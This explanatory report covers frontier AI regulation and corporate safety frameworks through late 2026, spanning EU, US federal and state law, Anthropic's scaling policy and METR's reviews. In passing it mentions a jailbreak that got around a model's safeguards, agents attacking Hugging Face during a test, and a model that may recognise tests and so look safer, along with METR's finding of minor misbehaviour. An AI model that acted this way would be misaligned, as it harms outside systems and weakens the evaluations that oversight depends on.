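Legislators justified postponing the high-risk duties by pointing to missing technical standards. A company would normally show that its recruitment software complies by following a standard that turns a broad requirement, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, into something measurable. Those standards were late, as were many of the national authorities meant to check compliance. The European Parliament and Council concluded that keeping the August 2026 date would have raised costs unjustifiably.

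This explanation is credible because, without standards, each company would have had to guess what the law meant and perhaps redo the work later. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) warns businesses against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause. The Omnibus did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, so it had no direct effect on how the EU supervises frontier models.

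Critics can point to how the delay was decided. *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in September 2025 Virkkunen still opposed a delay but insisted that the standards had to be ready. Two months later, the Commission proposed a delay. The final text appeared on 24 July 2026, nine days before the old deadline, which Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* calls the very last minute. Companies that had prepared on time had already paid to do so. Those that had waited gained 16 months, enough for the task horizon to double four times at the recent pace, and may well wait again before the next deadline.

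The new dates are also fixed. The Commission had proposed that the duties start once it confirmed that standards and guidance were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The Parliament and the Council made those the start dates instead. Businesses can plan around them more easily, but the duties will not start earlier if the standards are ready sooner.

The critics' best argument is that products sold during the delay can escape the new requirements. The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The Omnibus postponed this date along with the duties, and clarified that one unit sold before the cut-off exempts all later units of the same type and model. A company that first sells a recruitment system in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design indefinitely without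 meeting the requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

Many of these products will eventually come under the law because they are redesigned often, and the fastest-changing ones will probably lose the exemption first. But the late standards justified only a later start for the duties, not a later cut-off for the exemption. Legislators could have kept the cut-off at August 2026 and required everything sold after that date to comply once the standards were ready.

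## United States law and international agreements

The EU put its rules into one law, which took more than five years to become enforceable. The US government acted within a year of ChatGPT's launch, but mostly through executive orders, which the next president can revoke. By December 2026, Congress had passed no law regulating frontier model developers, and the only binding American rules written for them came from the states.

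### Federal orders and their reversals

President Joe Biden signed the first major order on 30 October 2023. It required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times GPT-4's compute, to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the model against theft, and the results of its safety tests. The order did not let officials block a release. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule for regular reports, but it had not finished the rule when Donald Trump returned to office and revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

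In May 2025 the Trump administration's Commerce Department also announced that it would rescind Biden's export controls on advanced AI because they "would have stifled American innovation" (quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026).

Policy changed again after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in an administration that had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. On 2 June Trump signed the order that created the voluntary review of models before release. A May draft had provided for 90 days of access, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), but Trump postponed the signing after industry objected, and the final order provided for 30 days.

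Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", Newsday reports. The new order restored only part of what Trump had revoked 16 months earlier. It again gave officials a way to learn about powerful models before the public did, but companies can decline to take part in the new review, whereas Biden's order had obliged them to report. The new order's stronger provisions concern the government's own computers. For instance, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* gives the committee in charge of national security systems 30 days to prioritise their cyber defence.

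### The suspension of Anthropic's models

Ten days after Trump signed that order, the government used a much stronger power. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a directive received on 12 June barred all foreign nationals from the company's most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use. The ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer.

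The government never published the directive. According to Just Security, its most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs an export licence. The department had often sent such letters about chips bound for China, but never one this broad. Using an existing power let the department act without waiting for Congress.

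The reason was a reported jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies Amazon as the company that found it. Anthropic objected that the demonstration had uncovered only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. Outsiders can't tell who was right because the government published neither its evidence nor its standard.

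The Commerce Department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on the release of future models, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026).

The models were unavailable worldwide within hours of the directive, which shows that the United States can act faster than AI develops when officials already have the legal power. But other companies could not tell from the case which flaws would get a model suspended. Some observers suspected that officials had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which makes that explanation less likely,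 although Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

The next federal measure was also voluntary. On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump at the White House. It relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The accord was still in place in December, but it does not meet Liu's test for a substantive response because it creates no enforceable duty.

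### State laws

California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have covered models that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan, the ability to shut a model down and, from January 2026, yearly outside audits. The state could have sued them over serious harm. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), published by the technology industry association CCIA, summarises Newsom's objection as a concern that the bill was too broad and poorly matched to risk.

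Critics also feared that the bill would write into law a compute threshold that could become outdated, as the EU's has, according to the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025). State legislators responded by emphasising transparency over liability. Newsom signed the first of the new laws, SB 53, a year after the veto.

| Law | Main duties | Companies covered | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (September 2025) | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties need revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 |
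| New York RAISE Act (December 2025) | Much the same, with 72 hours to report an incident | Nearly the same | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 (mid-2026) | Much the same, plus independent audits | Nearly the same | Audits had not begun by early December 2026 |
| California's 2026 legislation on verifiers | The state designates and oversees organisations that verify AI risks | Verification organisations | Designations had not begun by early December 2026 |

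The first three laws have nearly identical definitions and enforcement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, so a company can largely meet them with one set of documents. OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a national standard. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes the status of the audits and verifiers.

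The critics of SB 1047 were right about compute, as the comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 showed within a year of the veto. SB 53 still uses the same fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but it asks less of companies that it covers unnecessarily. They have to publish some documents, whereas SB 1047 would also have made them pay for audits. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

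The veto also blocked the audits that SB 1047 would have required from January 2026, and no state audit requirement was operating 11 months later. The penalties in SB 53, which replaced SB 1047, are small. It allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, while the EU could fine a company with $500 million in revenue more than 15 times as much.

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to challenge state AI laws and threatening to withhold some federal funding from states that had them. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, responded that "an executive order can't block states", according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). SB 53 took effect on schedule a few weeks later. By June 2026 the White House had given no sign of taking a state to court or withholding money under the order, and state legislators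 had introduced more AI bills than the year before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026).

Supporters of binding rules argue that companies can withdraw voluntary promises, but the American record suggests that some binding measures can be withdrawn too. Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement in a day, and private talks ended the Commerce Department's compulsory suspension of Anthropic's models within three weeks. SB 53 survived a direct attack by the president because it is a statute, which only a court, Congress or California's legislature could remove.

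### Competition with China

Trump justified the order against state laws partly by the need to keep pace with China. He gave a similar reason for postponing the federal review in May 2026, saying he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead", according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026). On this view, if safety rules slow American companies, China gains and may be less careful.

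So far, state transparency rules have not visibly slowed the companies. SB 53 had been in force for nine months when METR judged that Anthropic, which is based in California, was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This is weak evidence about stricter rules, because SB 53 lets a company release any model as long as it makes the required disclosures. The June suspension, by contrast, directly hurt American customers, who also lost access to both models, most of them for 18 days.

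The administration did not apply the argument consistently either. In December 2025, the same month as the order against state laws, it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May officials had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later stopped its H200 shipments. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Still, an administration worried mainly about China's progress would have more reason to restrict advanced chips than to oppose published safety plans.

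### Summits, talks and China's own rules

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's launch, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Companies made safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement.

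The summits' names show how priorities changed. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley, France an "AI Action Summit", and India an "AI Impact Summit" in February 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a move from safety and governance towards sovereignty, investment and adoption. In the 27 months between the Bletchley and Indian summits, models became far more capable, but governments agreed on no binding limits for them. The Council of Europe opened a binding AI treaty for signature in September 2024, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no technical safety requirements for frontier models.

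The summits' main practical results were the safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report, which help governments notice risks but do not require anyone to act on them.

In September 2026, after Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Even without a treaty, officials could use the channel, for example, to establish that an attack by one country's AI agent on the other's computers was an accident. Neither measure limits what companies may build, and Trump has shown little interest in such limits. According to Kornbluh, he said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology.

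China adopted binding domestic rules much faster. Its regulators published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect on 15 August, less than nine months after ChatGPT's launch. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect 32 months after the launch, and SB 53 took effect after 37. Chinese regulators could act without a vote in parliament and build on earlier rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. The 2023 rules require providers of publicly available services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules focus heavily on political content and exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so their quick adoption is weak evidence of how fast China could control a dangerous model inside a laboratory.

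### Congress after the 2026 election

Congress was still stalled on AI in September 2026, when some House Democrats asked the speaker to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. The new Congress meets in January 2027.

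The main ideas before it are still proposals, and some have not reached the stage of a formal bill.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, under revision | Transparency, incident reports and evaluation by licensed outside verifiers |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July | Certain developers must be able to shut their systems down |
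| SAFE AI Act | Outline published on 19 November | Safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers |
| Senator Mark Kelly's framework | Proposal | Agencies get six months to define AI hazard levels and the safeguards for each |
| Anthropic's draft | Circulated privately, leaked in October | Safety plans, outside evaluators and a narrow power to block models through a court |

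Bills expire when a Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce the two July bills in January unless they pass first.

The FRONTIER Act is meant to avoid locking specific tests into law. It sets a general standard of adequately reducing catastrophic risk and lets competing verifiers, whose licences the government can revoke, choose the tests. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model, argues that verifiers could then improve their methods without a new law. But Fathom also wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, rather than only when a catastrophe is imminent. The bill still uses a fixed number to define a frontier model, which is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

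The SAFE AI Act would go further. According to Kornbluh, testers assigned by the government would check models before release or broad internal use. Checks before internal use would cover some risks that the EU AI Act may miss because it excludes research and testing. The sponsors are two Democrats and a Republican. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could adopt stricter rules.

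Whether states keep that freedom is one of the main disputes. The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft by the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall because of this clause. A ban on state laws would lock in any gaps in the federal law, just as critics of early regulation worry about locking in bad rules. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is now reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, though her Republican co-author has not agreed.

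Anthropic's draft bill would make a repeat of the June suspension much harder. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend the model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Anthropic has a good case for requiring evidence and a judge, since the government acted in June without presenting evidence or going to a judge. But this does not require such a high threshold, because a court could review evidence just as well under a lower one. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite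 parts of the draft.

President Trump could veto any of these bills. Before the election he said that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won, but added that "at some point we'll probably make deals", according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted to override, 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join them. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, which the Democrats could reach with only four Republicans.

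Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who favours much stricter rules, thinks 60 Senate votes are probably achievable but that overriding a veto would be hard. He expects more from popular single measures, such as protection against the theft of models, and from bills that Trump can't easily veto, such as the yearly defence bill. By 1 December the House leaders of both parties supported adding limits on chip exports to that bill. There is no such agreement on rules for AI developers, and AP found no consensus on which core ideas should become law.

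States may therefore act first again. Democrats gained six governorships in November, for a total of 30. In California, an expert report commissioned by Newsom proposes that state-licensed auditors continuously oversee the largest companies and that the state be able to order a dangerous model shut down. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor will make most of the decisions on those proposals.

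## The companies' own safety frameworks

SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, a policy that ties levels of model capability to required safeguards. Several companies had written one before any law required it. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, less than ten months after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 companies that have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's.

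### If-then commitments

A company first describes a dangerous ability that its models don't yet have. One example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The company sets a threshold for that ability and tests its models as they improve. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place before continuing. Deciding this in advance should save time, because nobody has to negotiate the response after the ability appears.

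Anthropic called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 includes stronger protection against model theft, as well as classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic (2026) explains that it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels mostly blank, because it hoped to fill them in once it knew more about the models that would need them.

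OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into levels too. A model is "High" if it could strengthen existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit the following February, with thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chooses its own thresholds, and governments attached no penalty for breaking these promises.

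The Seoul commitments don't meet Liu's test for a substantive response, but the companies' frameworks had a lasting effect on the law. Williams and Freund describe the frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. Companies tried out an idea that legislators made partly compulsory about two years later. The legal duties don't stop a company from loosening its voluntary promises. Anthropic, for example, keeps a separate document for its legal obligations and can rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy with its board's approval.

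### What happened at the thresholds

Companies have announced several cases in which a model reached a threshold or might have done so.

| Date | Model | Threshold | Company's conclusion | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3, for help with weapons such as biological ones | Could not rule it out | Active at release |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | High in biology | No definitive evidence, treated as High | Active at release |
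| February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity | Treated as High as a precaution | Active at release |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Reached | Restricted release, but some internal work had fallen short of the new controls |

The last case is the only one in which the company concluded that its model had reached the threshold. In the others, the company acted as though the model had, because it couldn't show that the model hadn't.

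Anthropic describes the biological weapons risk from its models as being in a "zone of ambiguity". The models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue that the risk is low. But passing a written test doesn't show that a model would help someone make a weapon in a laboratory, so Anthropic can't show that the risk is high either. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available before they end.

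Anthropic is right to apply its own safeguards when it can't rule out a danger, since waiting for proof could mean waiting until someone gets hurt. This approach has been much less useful for persuading anyone else. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to convince governments and competitors to act, but a company has a weak case if it can say only that a danger hasn't been ruled out.

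The companies acted early on biology. Anthropic had its if-then rule in place 20 months before the first model that triggered it, and the safeguards were ready when it released that model. This is one of the few responses to AI that came before the ability it addressed, so it is an exception to the claim that responses come too late. Anthropic also says the rule led its staff to develop better classifiers.

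But Anthropic had narrowed its definition of "ready" eight days before it released Opus 4. On 14 May 2025, it dropped the ASL-3 security standard's requirement to protect the model against theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasonably explained that the danger at this level comes from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that very few employees could steal a model. Still, a company is unlikely to fail a standard that it can change a week before it has to meet it.

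OpenAI had less time for cybersecurity. It first treated a model as High in February 2026 and reached Critical less than seven months later, which is 1.7 doublings if the task horizon doubles every four months. On 7 August it said that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI had therefore been using the model before some of those controls were in place everywhere. The controls came before the September release, when OpenAI limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. But safeguards at release may come too late for a model that could attack other organisations' computers while it is being tested.

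### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, removed that language.

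The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept all its existing protections, including ASL-3, but loosened its commitments to stronger ones that future models might need. These include security that could stop a government from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anthropic now recommends that level of security to the industry but doesn't promise to reach it alone.

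Anthropic's main reason is that pausing alone would achieve little. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while the others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The company that paused could also no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It adds that a single company may be unable to put some high-level safeguards in place. The think tank RAND describes its own strictest security standard, meant to withstand the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

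Another argument for the change, reported by Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold. Doing so could have forced the company to pay for very costly safeguards or stop work.

The two researchers disliked the new version at first and became more positive as they studied it. They accept that the collective problem is real, and they would rather a company honestly describe what it will do than make a promise it would probably break. But they think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. An actual pause would also have shown the public that the company took the danger seriously. A published report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending the release won't have the same effect. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may use its retreat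 as an excuse for their own.

People disagree about how much of a promise Anthropic broke. The 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar exception to its framework in April 2025. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by someone involved in Anthropic's policy, concedes that people could easily have thought the company had committed itself irrevocably. Anthropic did little to correct that impression while it helped the company's reputation.

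Anthropic's argument is strong against an indefinite pause but much weaker against a short one, because a company can delay for a few weeks without losing its place at the frontier. Anthropic could have kept a promise to delay for a limited time or, as Williams and Freund suggest, guaranteed a minimum number of safety staff and required the board's approval before deploying very capable models. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which made no exception for careless competitors.

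The February rewrite was the largest of eight revisions in less than three years.

| Version | Date | Some of the main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; the ability to replicate autonomously no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | More thresholds; no promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
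| 2.2 | May 2025 | Fewer insiders covered by the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No commitment to pause; regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Research threshold redefined twice; trustees can demand an outside review |

By Collingridge's standard of keeping decisions correctable, these policies do far better than the EU's compute threshold. Some of the corrections added information, such as the risk reports due every three to six months, which cover certain models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why it decided to proceed. According to Williams and Freund, no other frontier company did this in a structured way. But nobody outside Anthropic had to agree to the changes that weakened the policy. Testing every six months instead of three also means the task horizon can double one and a half times between full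 tests.

Surprisingly, version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework dropped the earlier policy's references to cyber operations, which had been under assessment but were not a formal risk category. Six weeks later, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of what it could do in cyberattacks. This was the company's most cautious decision of the year so far, and it didn't depend on any threshold in the framework. It suggests that Anthropic used good judgment but was less able to predict which thresholds it would need.

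OpenAI's framework covered cybersecurity but also proved inadequate. In August 2026, after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, the company announced it would rewrite its safety rules.

### The threshold for automated research

Models that can do AI research could speed up progress toward every other threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, the AI research threshold is met if its models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress becomes twice as fast, plausibly in large part because of automation, and the trend is likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

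"Twice as fast" means two years of normal progress in one. Anthropic gives an example in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace it would grow

$$9^2 = 81\text{-fold}$$

in a year. The number of doublings rises from 3.2 to 6.3. The new pace has to be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. "Sustained" means over at least three generations of models, so a single unusually good year doesn't set the baseline.

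Anthropic changed this definition in April 2026 and again on 8 July. Under the July version, the threshold isn't met if AI dramatically speeds up research but other problems slow it down by as much. Anthropic said that it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement and that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision came one week before the cut-off date for models in the August risk report. That timing looks convenient, although Anthropic declared the revised threshold met four months later.

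#### METR's reviews

The February risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. In its review that May, METR found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. METR objected to the weak staff survey, in which Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one, and to the structure of the argument. Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. Six months later, METR found that something like this speedup was already happening at Anthropic.

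METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report depended heavily on evidence the public couldn't see, such as internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

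In November METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. But Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not. The case that Anthropic had crossed the threshold was stronger for October, when METR put the pace at about double. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it.

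#### Anthropic's declaration

Anthropic revealed its own view in the documents for its share sale, which US law required it to keep accurate. Zinner compares three versions of the same passage. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, it said it had met the threshold.

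Anthropic based the declaration on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. In the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic says it doesn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though the company is uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

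Counting expected progress is a good rule because test scores show a faster pace only after the research behind it is done, so a company that waits for them will act late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Anthropic doesn't say which models it expects, when it expects them or how much acceleration they would bring, and it removed its forecasts from METR's public report.

The old fear was that companies would be reluctant to declare they had crossed a threshold if doing so had heavy consequences. Anthropic's declaration fits the argument for version 3.0, under which crossing the threshold no longer requires a pause. Legal liability towards investors is at least as likely an explanation, because Anthropic disclosed the news in its prospectus and, as far as Zinner could find, did not announce it on its news or policy pages.

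### What the policy requires now

At this threshold Anthropic plans to:

- carry out ambitious research into protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers;
- keep central records of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or by AI systems;
- examine its models systematically for dangerous tendencies, and test whether its methods would find them;
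- get better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its reward programme for outside testers combined.

Anthropic also has to report on the results, with review by at least one outside expert. These are mostly goals for building up safeguards, and the company doesn't have to meet any of them before it trains or uses the next model.

It recommends far more for the industry. A developer at this threshold should have a strong argument that nobody, including a top-tier state or the developer's own chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also show that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. If AI did much of the work behind that argument, the developer should consider whether the AI might have manipulated the evidence.

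Anthropic promises to delay its work until it has such an argument only under certain conditions. One is that there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model. This condition is unlikely to be met soon, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic must also delay if all its close competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse, but that requires strong evidence about companies that publish even less than Anthropic does. The strictest part of the policy would therefore probably apply only if Anthropic were far ahead or its competitors were unusually open.

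In practice Anthropic did more than this. On 30 November Amodei announced that it was moving over 100 more employees to safety work, had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and would begin pretraining its next model at least six weeks late. According to Mathur, no incident prompted the delay. The delay is modest, about a third of the time the task horizon takes to double, but Anthropic chose it without waiting for its competitors, which counts against the view that a company can't slow down alone.

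In a letter to investors, Anthropic's founders acknowledged that safe development might require slowing the growth of capabilities, especially when AI itself drives that growth, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, is gloomier about the main filing in October, which he takes to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. He adds that the company presents AI that improves AI as the core of its business plan and expects to lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, the threshold calls for caution about the capability Anthropic most needs to develop.

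### Outside checks

A company with a safety framework sets its own thresholds, tests its own models and decides whether they have crossed those thresholds. Outsiders have mostly been unimpressed. In July 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI rated how well AI companies manage risk, and Anthropic scored highest, at 35%. Because such ratings depend largely on what companies publish, they are more likely to reveal that a company hasn't made a commitment than that it has broken one.

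Reviewers can assess a company more thoroughly when they have access to its private evidence. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to regularly assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company and combine the results into industry-wide reports. By then METR had reviewed a trial risk report by Anthropic and assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release. METR's *Featured Research* lists its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026 and covering February and March.

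Some of the reviews revealed weaknesses that readers of the companies' reports might have missed. In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage the work people gave it. METR agreed that the risk of a resulting catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". But it considered several steps of the argument weak, and it found minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's own assessment had missed. METR also suspected that the model's ability to recognise tests had made the results look better than they were.

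METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In both this review and the one in May, Anthropic's argument was not strong enough by itself, and the rest of the confidence came from releasing the model and seeing what happened. That method works only if the model turns out to be harmless, and Anthropic's reports were supposed to make it unnecessary.

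The reviews also come late. METR published its judgment of Anthropic's July models on 5 November, almost four months after the cut-off date. By then the task horizon had roughly doubled, and Anthropic had trained stronger models. Anthropic's policy is now to ask reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report.

Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a report covers a model past the research threshold and leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. It isn't clear that this duty applies yet, because Anthropic based its declaration on future models and its overall pace, not on any current model. But in the same filing, Anthropic dropped an earlier statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. In any case, Anthropic's plan for the threshold includes outside review. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. METR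 works unpaid, but it can review only what the companies let it see.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, has had the power to demand a review, and reviewers have needed its approval. This gives someone other than management a say. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and he considers the trust better suited to corporate governance than to AI safety.

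The newest idea is the embedded evaluator, an outside expert who works inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting such evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment. METR's autumn assessment was a separate project, but McCandlish called it "a good illustration of why we think evaluators are a good idea", as quoted by ETV Bharat. METR's team needed 11 weeks to collect and understand its evidence. Evaluators embedded all year would have had a head start and could have followed the acceleration as it happened.

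More access for evaluators won't help the public much if the company still controls what they can publish, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment. Amodei's November proposal would partly solve this by legally requiring embedded evaluators and letting regulators block training, internal use and release when the risks are unacceptable. An evaluator who can report to such a regulator can be useful without publishing trade secrets. Under the voluntary version, an evaluator who finds something alarming may be able to tell only the company.

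## Alignment and safety research

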